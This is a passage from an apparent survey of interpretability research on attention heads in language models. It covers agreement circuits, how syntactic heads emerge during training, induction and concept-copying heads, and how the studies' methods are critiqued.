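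| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia text | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with 13 new subjects (82% sufficiency) and 36 new pairs of verb forms (85%). Necessity is lowest for "The guard", which makes sense because the model predicts the verb at the subject itself and doesn't have to move the number from one word to another.

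The circuit failed most clearly on prompts with an added adverb. After "The guard near the doctors often", the model still strongly favored the right verb, but the circuit's sufficiency fell to 42%. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons in the last stage are specific to predictions made directly after a noun phrase, and that the model uses other neurons after an adverb.

This is good evidence for a mechanism, the fifth claim on Huang's ladder, but only for one route through the model. Head 15-2 also carries some of the number signal. Head 13-7 takes about half as much of the signal from the preposition as from the subject, which means earlier components have already copied the number to the preposition. The small circuit leaves out this indirect path. It also excludes the first feed-forward block because ablating that block raised prediction error so much, although the model may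 first compute a noun's number there.

The experiments show what head 13-7 transports and which neurons use it, but not how the head's query-key part picks out "guard" instead of "doctors". This is the biggest gap in the account, and picking the right noun is arguably the most grammatical part of the problem. The study also tested the head only on agreement, so we don't know what else it does.

### A head that works in English and Spanish

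Two years earlier, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, had found a similar arrangement in Google's Gemma 2B. They used minimal pairs of sentences with a relative clause after the subject, and patched each head's output at the last word of one sentence into the other. The head with the largest effect was, by coincidence, also numbered 13-7.

This head's outputs vary mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. A single neuron in the same layer's feed-forward block responds to this signal. Positive values of the neuron promote forms such as "are" and "were", and negative values promote "is" and "was".

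Patching identified the same head in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà then added the direction they had found with English sentences to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, and the model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction on sentences with plural subjects made the model switch to singular verbs, and its top predictions other than verbs mostly stayed the same. This is stronger evidence for a shared representation of number than finding the same head in both languages, since one head could write two unrelated signals.

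They found comparable heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction fully reversed the Spanish verb's number only for plural subjects. They studied no other model family.

The most important head in Gemma 2B spreads its attention broadly over the sentence, so attention maps would have been a poor guide to it. Another head, 17-4, attends mainly to the subject noun but has a smaller effect on the verb. A search for a "subject head" like the one Clark and colleagues ran on BERT would probably have identified 17-4 instead.

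*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* extends the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. Pairs of languages that both mark agreement on the verb had more similar sets of important heads than pairs in which only one does. English became more similar to the agreement-marking languages in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending. However, the prompts were artificial (e.g. "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she"), so the heads may partly reflect how models complete a conjugation table.

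### A weaker case in GPT-2

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) looks for a circuit made only of attention heads and leaves all the feed-forward blocks intact. It ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by patching, then adds them one at a time as long as accuracy improves. Heads outside the circuit receive values from other prompts.

For the simplest prompts, such as "Alice" followed by "walks" or "walk", 12 heads reached an accuracy of 65%, compared with 70% for the whole model. With plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", 23 heads reached only 53%, compared with 88% for the whole model. When harder conditions were combined, it took 125 heads, most of those in the model, to reach 80%, while the whole model reached 100%.

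The 12-head result is weak evidence of a circuit for agreement. Guessing would score 50%, and the right answer to the simplest prompts is always the singular form, so heads that raised the probability of "walks" regardless of the subject could score perfectly. The subject is also the last word of the prompt, so no head needs to carry its number to a later position. Africa suggests that the greedy search may have missed heads that matter only in combination, and that the chosen heads may just attend to the first word or to a name. The large circuits therefore don't show that agreement in GPT-2 is spread over a hundred heads.

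### How much of the work do heads do?

In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rewrite sentences, for example by turning "The scientist discovered the formula" into "The formula was discovered by the scientist". To find the components responsible, they set individual heads and feed-forward blocks to zero and measured how much the probability of the correct next token fell.

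Several heads contributed to each kind of rewriting, and none was a bottleneck. Chen and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%.

Part of the disagreement with Yao and colleagues is only apparent, because a component's share of the total effect doesn't measure whether it is necessary. Suppose one feed-forward block detects the plural, a head carries that information to the last word, and a second feed-forward block selects the verb. Removing any of the three destroys agreement, so all three are necessary and have equal effects. Grouped by type, feed-forward blocks then account for 67% of the total effect and attention for 33%, which is almost exactly Chen and colleagues' split, even though the head is indispensable. The real circuits have a similar structure. In Gemma 2B, feed-forward blocks after the main head make most of the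 direct contribution to the verb's logit, but they depend on the number signal that the head provides.

The ablations differ in other ways that probably favour feed-forward blocks in Chen and colleagues' experiment:

- **Size.** A whole feed-forward block is a much larger unit than one head, and self-repair can hide the effect of removing a single head.
- **Replacement value.** Chen and colleagues used zero ablation, so some of the damage may come from losing a block's constant output and have nothing to do with syntax.
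- **Measure.** The probability of one correct token depends on everything the model needs to produce that word. The agreement gap compares two forms of the same verb, so damage that affects both forms equally cancels out.

Earlier work on Pythia also suggests that method matters. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) described agreement in Pythia models as a task dominated by feed-forward blocks, without "much attention head activity". Yao and colleagues' circuit could fit that description, since it has 18 neurons and only one head, but the number of active heads doesn't show how much the task depends on that one head.

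Even the same method can find different circuits for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search that deletes unimportant connections, and varied how common the words in the prompts were. For agreement in five Pythia models, the search found different circuits for common and rare words. But the circuits worked on each other's prompts, and the connections most of them shared gave nearly all of the accuracy. Finding different circuits is therefore weak evidence that a model uses different mechanisms.

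The task must also explain some of the difference. Agreement needs one piece of information, singular or plural, from one place. Rewriting a sentence in the passive means finding the object, moving it to the front, choosing an auxiliary and changing the verb, so a single head is unlikely to do all of that. Even for agreement, the circuit can depend on the sentence. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that in Pythia-70M, the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase overlap heavily with each other, but less with the circuit for simple agreement.

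The choice of model seems to matter least to how concentrated the work is. Llama 3 8B has eight times as many heads as pythia-1b, which could spread the work across more of them. But *Separating Syntax from Language* used patching experiments to find one head in that same Llama model with a strong influence on sentence structure, and Gemma 7B also has a leading agreement head. However, the three pythia-410m seeds without a dominant head show that the concentration can vary by chance alone.

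My best guess is that the method explains most of the 65% figure and the task explains most of the missing bottleneck. Running Chen and colleagues' ablations on agreement in pythia-1b would test this directly, because the task, the model and the main head would all be known in advance.

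## How grammar-tracking heads form during training

Most of the evidence so far comes from fully trained models. Ablation can show that such a model depends on a head, but not that it needed the head to learn grammar. For example, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) amplified the outputs of three heads in a fully trained Pythia 1B. The model then did as well or better on sentences in which a phrase is separated from its verb, as in "What did the cat chase?" These heads evidently help with such sentences, but a model that never formed them might have learned to handle the sentences another way.

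*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023; not the Chen of the Llama 3 rewriting study) describes two ways to misread an attention head in a finished model. The head's attention pattern may be a side effect of training with no function. Or the head may be vestigial, meaning that it was useful early in training and no longer is. If the rest of the network has adapted to its presence, ablating it would still do damage and make it look essential.

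They also compared 25 copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. The copies whose attention matched grammar best were no better than the others at predicting words or at grammatical tests. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) similarly reports that the syntactic scores of trained probes did not explain how well models did on grammatical tests. But all 25 copies of BERT had presumably formed grammar-tracking heads, so comparing them can't show what happens without such heads. That requires training a model that doesn't form them.

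### A sudden rise in two steps

Chen and colleagues call heads' tendency to specialise in particular grammatical relations "syntactic attention structure" (SAS). They measure it by using the best head for each relation to predict words' syntactic parents, then calculating the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the share of words whose parent is predicted correctly.

Chen and colleagues test BERT's grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with the same sentence ending in "himself". The model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. BERT doesn't assign probabilities to whole sentences, so they score each sentence by hiding one token at a time and adding up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens.

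In each of three BERT-base training runs, started from scratch with different random seeds, the loss (the error in predicting hidden words) dropped steeply at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps. UAS jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and soon afterwards BLiMP accuracy began to climb.

Chen and colleagues locate these jumps with a formula instead of by eye. For a measure $f$ and an interval $\Delta$, the break is the step $t$ at which the curve bends upwards most sharply:

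$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big].$$

If UAS is 20, 22 and 45 at three evenly spaced checkpoints, it rises by 2 and then by 23, so the middle checkpoint scores 21, the difference between the two gains.

Accuracy can make gradual progress look sudden, because an answer counts as wrong until it crosses a threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the attention weight on the correct word and the relative probability of the correct sentence, and both still rose suddenly.

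The order of events suggests that the heads make the grammatical ability possible, but it is still only a correlation in time.

### Rewarding and penalising the pattern

To test for causation, Chen and colleagues changed what the model was trained to do. For each pair of grammatically linked words, they take the largest attention weight that any head in any layer assigns in each direction, and add the two:

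$$\gamma_{ij} = \max_{k} a^{(k)}_{ij} + \max_{k} a^{(k)}_{ji},$$

where $k$ runs over all the heads in the model.

They then add these scores to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij},$$

where $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $i$, according to an automatic parser. This extra term is the syntactic regulariser. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between linked words and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it.

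In "Cats chase mice", both nouns depend on the verb. Suppose the largest weights between "chase" and "mice" are 0.9 and 0.3, and those between "chase" and "Cats" are 0.5 and 0.3. The scores are 1.2 and 0.8, so with $\lambda = 0.001$ the penalty is 0.002. This tiny penalty adds up over a training sequence of 512 tokens, which contains hundreds of links. Because the formula takes the maximum over all heads, moving the pattern to a different head doesn't avoid the penalty.

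These are the results after 100,000 steps (about 13 billion tokens) and 300,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

| Attention between linked words | Loss, 100,000 | Loss, 300,000 | GLUE, 100,000 | GLUE, 300,000 | BLiMP, 100,000 | BLiMP, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 74% | 75% |
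| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 75% | 76% |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither jump clearly appeared, and BLiMP accuracy ended 13 points below normal. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical capabilities. I think this claim is a little too strong, because the suppressed model still scored 12 points above chance, about half the normal model's margin. They also acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these capabilities.

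Promoting the structure helped word prediction early in training but hurt it later. A loss of 1.77 means the model typically gives the hidden word a probability of about 17%, and a loss of 2.39 means about 9%. BLiMP accuracy was no higher than normal at 100,000 steps and two points higher at 300,000, well within the margin of error. So models seem to need some of this structure to learn grammar well, but forcing them to have more of it improves their grammar little, if at all, and makes them much worse at predicting words.

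### Why a short delay seemed to help

The suppressed model did better than the normal one for a while. Its loss dropped at around 6,000 steps, long before the normal model's steep drop. Chen and colleagues infer that it had found another strategy, probably one that relies on the content of distant words. The model first got better at predicting words from long stretches of context and only later from short ones, and its attention depended less on distance.

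If the two strategies compete, delaying the grammatical one might give the other a chance to develop. To test this, Chen and colleagues used a penalty to suppress the grammatical strategy at first, then removed the penalty at various points. When they removed it after 3,000 steps, UAS jumped earlier and by more than normal. When they removed it at around 6,000 steps, just as the alternative strategy was starting to develop, the models were the worst on every measure. With longer suppression, the jump in UAS weakened and eventually disappeared, even though the penalty was gone.

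The 3,000-step delay helped very little. At 100,000 steps, it lowered the loss from 1.77 to 1.75, which raises the typical probability of the hidden word from 17.0% to 17.4%. GLUE and BLiMP scores did not improve significantly. Chen and colleagues also picked 3,000 steps from several settings because it gave the lowest loss, then reported that same loss, so some of the advantage may be luck.

By 300,000 steps the advantage was gone, and both models had a loss of 1.55. Chen and colleagues report this in an appendix and conclude that the delay speeds up training but gives no lasting benefit. They did not analyse later checkpoints because longer runs often became unstable. The abstract's claim that brief suppression "improves model quality" is therefore true only of an intermediate stage of training.

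Timing matters because whether grammar-tracking heads form in these models seems to depend on what the model has already learned. Studying only finished models could not have shown this.

### Does the penalty affect more than syntax?

Chen and colleagues accept that the penalty may have lowered BLiMP scores by changing something besides grammatical attention. But they note that the penalty targets syntax as narrowly as they could manage, and that when they shifted the rise in UAS, the rise in BLiMP accuracy still followed it. They also acknowledge that the real cause may be something closely associated with the structure they measured.

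The table gives good evidence that the penalty did not simply make the model worse at everything. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed model had about the same loss (1.76) and GLUE score (0.73) as the normal model after 100,000 steps (1.77 and 0.74). But it scored only 62% on BLiMP, compared with the normal model's 74%. The margin of error is large, about five points for the suppressed model, but the damage seems concentrated in grammar.

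A harder objection is that the regulariser penalises attention to nearby words in general, because grammatically linked words are often neighbours. It would heavily penalise a head like Vig and Belinkov's previous-token head in GPT-2, which hardly responds to grammar. Attention to neighbours is useful for many things, including fixed phrases, and the suppressed BERT did attend much less to nearby words than the normal one. The promoted model doesn't help settle this, because rewarding attention between linked words also rewards attention to neighbours.

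A suitable control would penalise attention between *unlinked* words that are the same distance apart. If BLiMP accuracy fell just as far, the cause would be the loss of local attention, not of grammatical attention. Chen and colleagues don't report this control, so for now I conclude only that BERT needs strong attention between linked words to learn grammar well, not that the heads need to be selective for grammar.

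### Specialised heads and human reading

Aoyama and Wilcox applied the same measure and the same penalty to decoders, to answer a question from psycholinguistics. People read unexpected words more slowly, and a language model can estimate how unexpected a word is. Its surprisal is the negative log of the probability that the model gives it, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69 and a word with a probability of 1/100 has 4.6. To measure how humanlike a model is, they predict reading times from word length and frequency, then add surprisal and see how much the prediction improves:

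$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{with surprisal}} - LL_{\text{without}}.$$

As a model trains, this fit improves up to a point and then often gets worse, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Earlier research on Pythia put the peak at about two billion training tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that this number was a coincidence and that the peak marks the formation of specialised heads.

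They tracked grammatical heads, which they measured by UAS, and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it a more likely prediction. To measure induction, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and recorded how much each head attended to the token after the earlier occurrence. They also trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which changed how many tokens the models had seen when these heads formed. On three of the four collections of reading times, the point where the models best matched human reading shifted along with the point where the heads formed, over three orders of magnitude in the number of tokens. A model with no attention layers never showed a peak followed by a decline.

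The heads themselves don't seem to cause the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox removed one head at a time and checked whether removing more specialised heads improved the fit to reading times more. The correlation for induction heads was 0.7 in the smallest Pythia on one set of reading times. But the correlations tended to have opposite signs in GPT-2 and Pythia, and none of the 200 remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

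Aoyama and Wilcox then trained two-layer GPT-2 models with the syntactic regulariser. BLiMP accuracy fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the main suppression result also holds in a small decoder. At the end of training, the fit to human reading tended to be better than in the normal model, although it still declined somewhat in many of the penalised models. A similar penalty on induction heads had mixed effects. They conclude that forming specialised heads changes how the model learns afterwards, and that this later learning makes it less humanlike.

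This conclusion is plausible but uncertain. After the peak, the fit worsens as a model's predictions improve, so anything that limits that improvement might preserve the fit. The mixed results for induction heads are some evidence against this explanation, because the penalty on those heads also made the models worse at using earlier context but did not reliably improve the fit. The syntactic penalty also discourages attention to neighbours, which is the same problem it has in BERT.

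### The role of chance

UAS jumped at about the same time in all three of Chen and colleagues' runs. The timing of other abilities varies much more. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. The four simple tasks were copying a string, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and the task about Mary and John. They counted an ability as emerged once the right token became the model's top prediction.

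On the copying task, models of the same size trained from different seeds succeeded at very different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never succeeded. Larger models learned earlier on average, and all ten seeds succeeded at each of the two largest sizes.

Baherwani and colleagues then compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt but gave selected heads the later checkpoint's attention maps, leaving all the other weights unchanged. Replacing the maps of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the information if it attended to the right tokens, and was limited by the query-key part of its heads.

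They selected and tested the heads on the same prompt, so the measured effect is probably somewhat inflated. But the heads are not specific to one prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, the top 16 heads for two copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance.

To see why timing might be random, researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task in which each output bit depends on three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. One drop came when two heads together had just found the right inputs for one output bit. The order and timing of the drops varied with the random seed. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right inputs from the start, the model learned almost immediately. Models with more heads also learned faster, perhaps because each head searches separately for a useful pattern,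 so having more heads makes success more likely.

None of these tasks involves parsing, so applying the result to grammar-tracking heads is an extrapolation. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that chance affects the grammar a model learns, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit either of two rules. For "The dog that has barked can swim", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary ("Can the dog that has barked swim?"), while a simpler rule moves the first one ("Has the dog that barked can swim?"). In one setting with 80 random seeds and identical training data, most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences that distinguish the two, but some learned the simpler rule and scored 0%. The study didn't examine individual heads.

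These results don't necessarily conflict with the regular timing in BERT. UAS averages over many relations and heads, which smooths out random variation in any one of them, while Baherwani and colleagues timed single prompts. Yao and colleagues' Pythia models show both patterns. They all learned agreement early, but the head that tracked it differed between training seeds.

Grammar-tracking heads also need enough training data to form. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained a four-layer BERT for 10,000 steps on fixed sets of between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences. On small sets, the models soon overfitted and the unlabeled attachment score (UAS) stayed low, so more training on the same sentences did not make up for having too few. Over a fairly narrow range of larger sizes, UAS rose sharply. The rise occurred at about the same size for the four most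 common relations, including determiners and subjects.

Early in training, a model may rely on phrases it has memorized. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama-like decoders and divided BLiMP sentence pairs by whether their key phrase appeared word for word in the training text. For five kinds of grammatical contrast, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases before they did on the unfamiliar ones. Attention from the word that differs within a pair to the earlier word that determines its form was concentrated in a few heads. The researchers did not intervene on these heads, so the heads may accompany the move from memorized phrases to a general rule without causing it.

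## Heads that link words by meaning

The agreement head in pythia-1b copies only whether a noun is plural. A head could also copy what a word means, or attend to "car" and write "vehicle". Attention maps, such as that of BERT's coreference head, don't distinguish these cases, so research on meaning has concentrated on what heads write. Much of it builds on the induction head, which copies tokens regardless of their meaning.

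### How an induction head copies

Suppose a decoder has read "the red kite and the red" and must predict the next token. An induction head raises the probability of "kite", because "kite" followed "red" last time. Elhage and colleagues worked out how:

1. At "kite", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to "red" and adds a mark to the vector that means "the token before this one was 'red'".
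2. At the second "red", the induction head's query matches that mark, so the head attends to "kite".
3. The head's output-value part raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The mechanism needs two layers because the vectors at "kite" and the second "red" share no information at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The mark plays the same role as the third coordinate in the toy model of "Cats chase mice".

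Researchers call the second step prefix matching and the third copying. Aoyama and Wilcox's test with repeated random tokens measures prefix matching. In the version that Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use, the sequence has $s$ tokens, the repeat leaves out the last one, and the score is the average attention to the right earlier token:

$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} a_{s+i,\;i+1}.$$

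In "kite lamp seven kite lamp", an induction head attends from the second "kite" to the first "lamp", and from the second "lamp" to "seven". A head that does this with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.7 scores their average, 0.8. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on grammar or meaning.

The score measures only where a head attends. In an ordinary one-billion-parameter model that Şahin and colleagues trained, two of the ten highest-scoring heads made the correct token less likely.

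Induction also accounts for little of what heads do. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. Only 1.7% of attention outside attention sinks went to the token after the current token's previous occurrence. Almost every head mixed several operations, and the median head's most common operation accounted for 23% of its attention. A name like "induction head" therefore usually describes only part of a head's behaviour.

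### From copying to relations

In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that attend to one word and raise the probability of a different, related word. They called these semantic induction heads.

The researchers tested three grammatical relations (subject, object and modifier) and seven relations from knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities joined by labelled links. The seven were part-of, used-for, feature-of, hyponym-of (one thing is a kind of another), compare, evaluate-for and conjunction. They used InternLM2-1.8B, a decoder with 384 heads, and 1,000 paragraphs with annotated knowledge graphs.

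Their measure is the relation index. Suppose the model has read "Cats chase mice because", and we want to know whether a head links "chase" to its object, "mice". The head counts only if, from "because", it attends most to "chase", with a weight more than 2.2 times the next largest. Ren and colleagues then translate the head's output into probabilities over the vocabulary with the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

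$$p = \text{softmax}(x_j\, W_{OV}\, W_U).$$

For each token $k$ in the text so far, they keep only the amount by which its probability exceeds the average $\bar p$ of those tokens. The index is the related word's share of the total:

$$q_k = \max(0,\; p_k - \bar p), \qquad \text{relation index} = \frac{q_{\text{related}}}{\sum_k q_k}.$$

If "Cats", "chase", "mice" and "because" get probabilities of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.001, the average is 0.003. Only "chase" and "mice" exceed it, by 0.001 and 0.003, so the index is 0.003 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.75. Ren and colleagues average this value over all positions after both words and over all examples of the relation.

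The highest-scoring heads reached almost 0.3 for subjects and objects, and somewhat less for modifiers. In a baseline that replaced the related word with the tenth token in the text, every head scored below 0.1. About ten heads stood out for objects, while the subject relation was spread over more heads. Each knowledge-graph relation had between 5 and 15 prominent heads, some of which served several relations or worked in both directions.

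These scores are weaker evidence than they look. The index is a ratio, so the head in the example would still score 0.75 if all four probabilities were a thousand times smaller and the head had almost no effect on the output. The baseline is also easy to beat, since the tenth token may be far from the attended word or a very different kind of word. An unrelated noun at the same distance would be a fairer comparison.

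Another puzzle is that the published formula uses $x_j$, the vector at the current token ("because"), although a head writes from the tokens it attends to (here mostly "chase"). This may be only a notation error. If not, the index doesn't measure what the head writes from the word it attends to.

The word "semantic" needs the most qualification. Many entities have several tokens, so Ren and colleagues replaced each entity with a single capital letter. They also removed common function words. A sentence about a pen used for writing would then be about, say, "B" and "C", and the model could learn how they relate only from the surrounding text. The index also counts only words that have already appeared. At best, then, these heads follow relations that the text describes, and the experiment doesn't show that any head encodes what pens are used for.

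Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, describe heads that do seem to supply such knowledge. They gave the much larger Vicuna-33B puzzles like "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", where the answer, "animal", doesn't appear in the text. They traced back from the output with a gradient-based approximation to patching and found heads that attend to a word such as "car" and retrieve its category, "vehicle". Before that, other heads identify which person's possession matters. They traced these circuits partly by hand, on tasks the model already did well, so the results may not apply to the harder puzzles.

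### Do these heads explain in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt, for instance to learn a new task from a few examples. Ren and colleagues trained a separate model with 320 heads and tracked this ability through three stages. From the start of training, the model got better at using earlier text to predict later text. After about 400 steps, it began to copy the format of the examples, such as answering with a digit. After 1,000 to 2,000 steps, it began to find the rule behind the examples, such as labelling a fruit followed by a month "0" and a month followed by a fruit "1".

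The relation index of some heads rose from the start of training, and that of others rose only after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, when the model began to find rules. Ren and colleagues inferred that semantic induction heads play "a crucial role" in in-context learning. But this evidence is only a correlation over training, and many things improve in a model's first few thousand steps. They did not remove the heads or prevent them from forming, and their plots show only a sample of the heads whose index increased.

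Caution is warranted because researchers had drawn a similar conclusion about ordinary induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning, partly because they appeared just as the ability improved. The paper also found that some induction heads in large models did more abstract tasks as well as literal copying, but called this evidence only suggestive.

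*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* tested the idea with ablations in 12 models. It compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. To find function vector heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over prompts for one task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The two types overlap somewhat, so removing one can also damage the other. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the strongest function vector heads harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy when the strongest induction heads were kept.

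The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. The 2022 study measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads affect this difference because long texts contain repetition, but it is a poor measure of how well a model learns a task from examples.

Şahin and colleagues instead changed the training of a one-billion-parameter model. They excluded from the loss any token that completed a repeated pair (31.7% of all tokens), so training did little to reward copying. After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference (93.5%).

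The model still learned tasks whose answers it couldn't copy, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. It averaged 19.5% on 34 such tasks, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the right answer appeared in none of the examples, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the normal model. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time. One head still reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model, so the intervention weakened induction without eliminating it.

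Neither study tested semantic induction heads, so these may still matter. But for ordinary induction heads, appearing at the right time was a poor guide to how much the model depends on them, so I wouldn't put much weight on timing as evidence for semantic ones.

### Copying the meaning of a whole word

An ordinary induction head copies one token at a time. This doesn't help a model translate French "pommes de terre" into "potatoes", because the two expressions have different tokens and different numbers of tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposed that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name.

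To find them, they used names and words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The first prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, followed by "w". In the second prompt, other random tokens replace the whole first half, so there is no "waxwing" to copy. Feucht and colleagues took one head's output from the first prompt, at the token just before the final "w", and patched it into the second. The concept copying score is the resulting increase in the probability of "ax" *after* "w", averaged over 1,024 names:

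$$\text{concept copying} = \text{average of } \big[P(\text{second token} \mid \text{patched}) - P(\text{second token} \mid \text{not patched})\big].$$

A head that only copied the next token, "w", would not help here, because "w" is already in the prompt. A head that raises the probability of "ax" one step later must carry information about more of the word than "w". The token copying score uses random tokens instead of names and measures the increase for the next token.

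Single heads have tiny effects. Head 14-1, the best concept head in Llama-2-7b, raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011, about ten times as much as the runner-up. Feucht and colleagues also measured whether heads promoted the second of several random tokens. In all four models tested, the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names, so the concept heads aren't simply copying several tokens at a time.

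The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens within a word. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", token heads attend to the word's first token, "window", while concept heads attend to its last, "ane". Earlier research suggests that models gather a word's meaning at its last token, since a decoder has not processed the whole word before then.

Feucht and colleagues then removed heads with mean ablation, taking them in order of either score. The models had to complete lists, for example by translating ten words in the same order. For Llama-2-7b, the pattern was:

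| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Each kind of removal impairs a task that the other does not, so general damage to the model cannot explain either result. The model can still copy English words after either removal because it can copy them by token or by meaning. The two other recent models, Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results. The effects of the two removals differed less for single-token words, perhaps because a token head can then copy the whole word.

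Removing the top 32 token heads led models to paraphrase text they were asked to copy. Llama-2-7b was asked to repeat a sentence ending "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb" and wrote "borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light". Llama-3-8b was asked to copy a Python loop and wrote a one-line expression that did the same thing.

This probably happens because token heads normally supply the exact next token. Without them, concept heads still supply the meaning of the coming words, but the model has to generate the wording itself. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, citing a patient with the condition who read "canary" as "parrot". They chose 32 heads because this number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether, so the examples show what can happen but don't measure how often. The copy also lost some content, including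 the phrase "not without pleasure".

Removing concept heads harms translation, but that alone doesn't show that they carry meaning. In both Llama models, the best concept head is also by far the strongest function vector head, so removing it could also remove the signal to translate. Patching helps to separate the two roles. When Feucht and colleagues copied the outputs of concept heads from a prompt translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian to a prompt translating another word from Japanese into Chinese, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The effect for concept heads was strongest when about 80 of the 1,024 heads were patched, so this ability is spread over many heads.

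The output of these heads also seems to separate meaning from spelling. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) sums the output-value matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b, applies the result to the model's vectors for single words, and tests analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. The nearest word was the right one up to 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the original vectors. Matrices from token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Plural nouns worked with either set, but verb forms like "searches" worked only with token heads, possibly because a verb's ending mostly marks agreement and adds little meaning. This method still needs vectors from a running model, unlike attempts to infer relations from a head's weights alone.

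### Choosing between senses of a word

"Lamb" means an animal in "the friendly lamb" and a food in "the marinated lamb". The model starts with the same embedding for both, so some head has to add information from the adjective. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for such heads in two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters.

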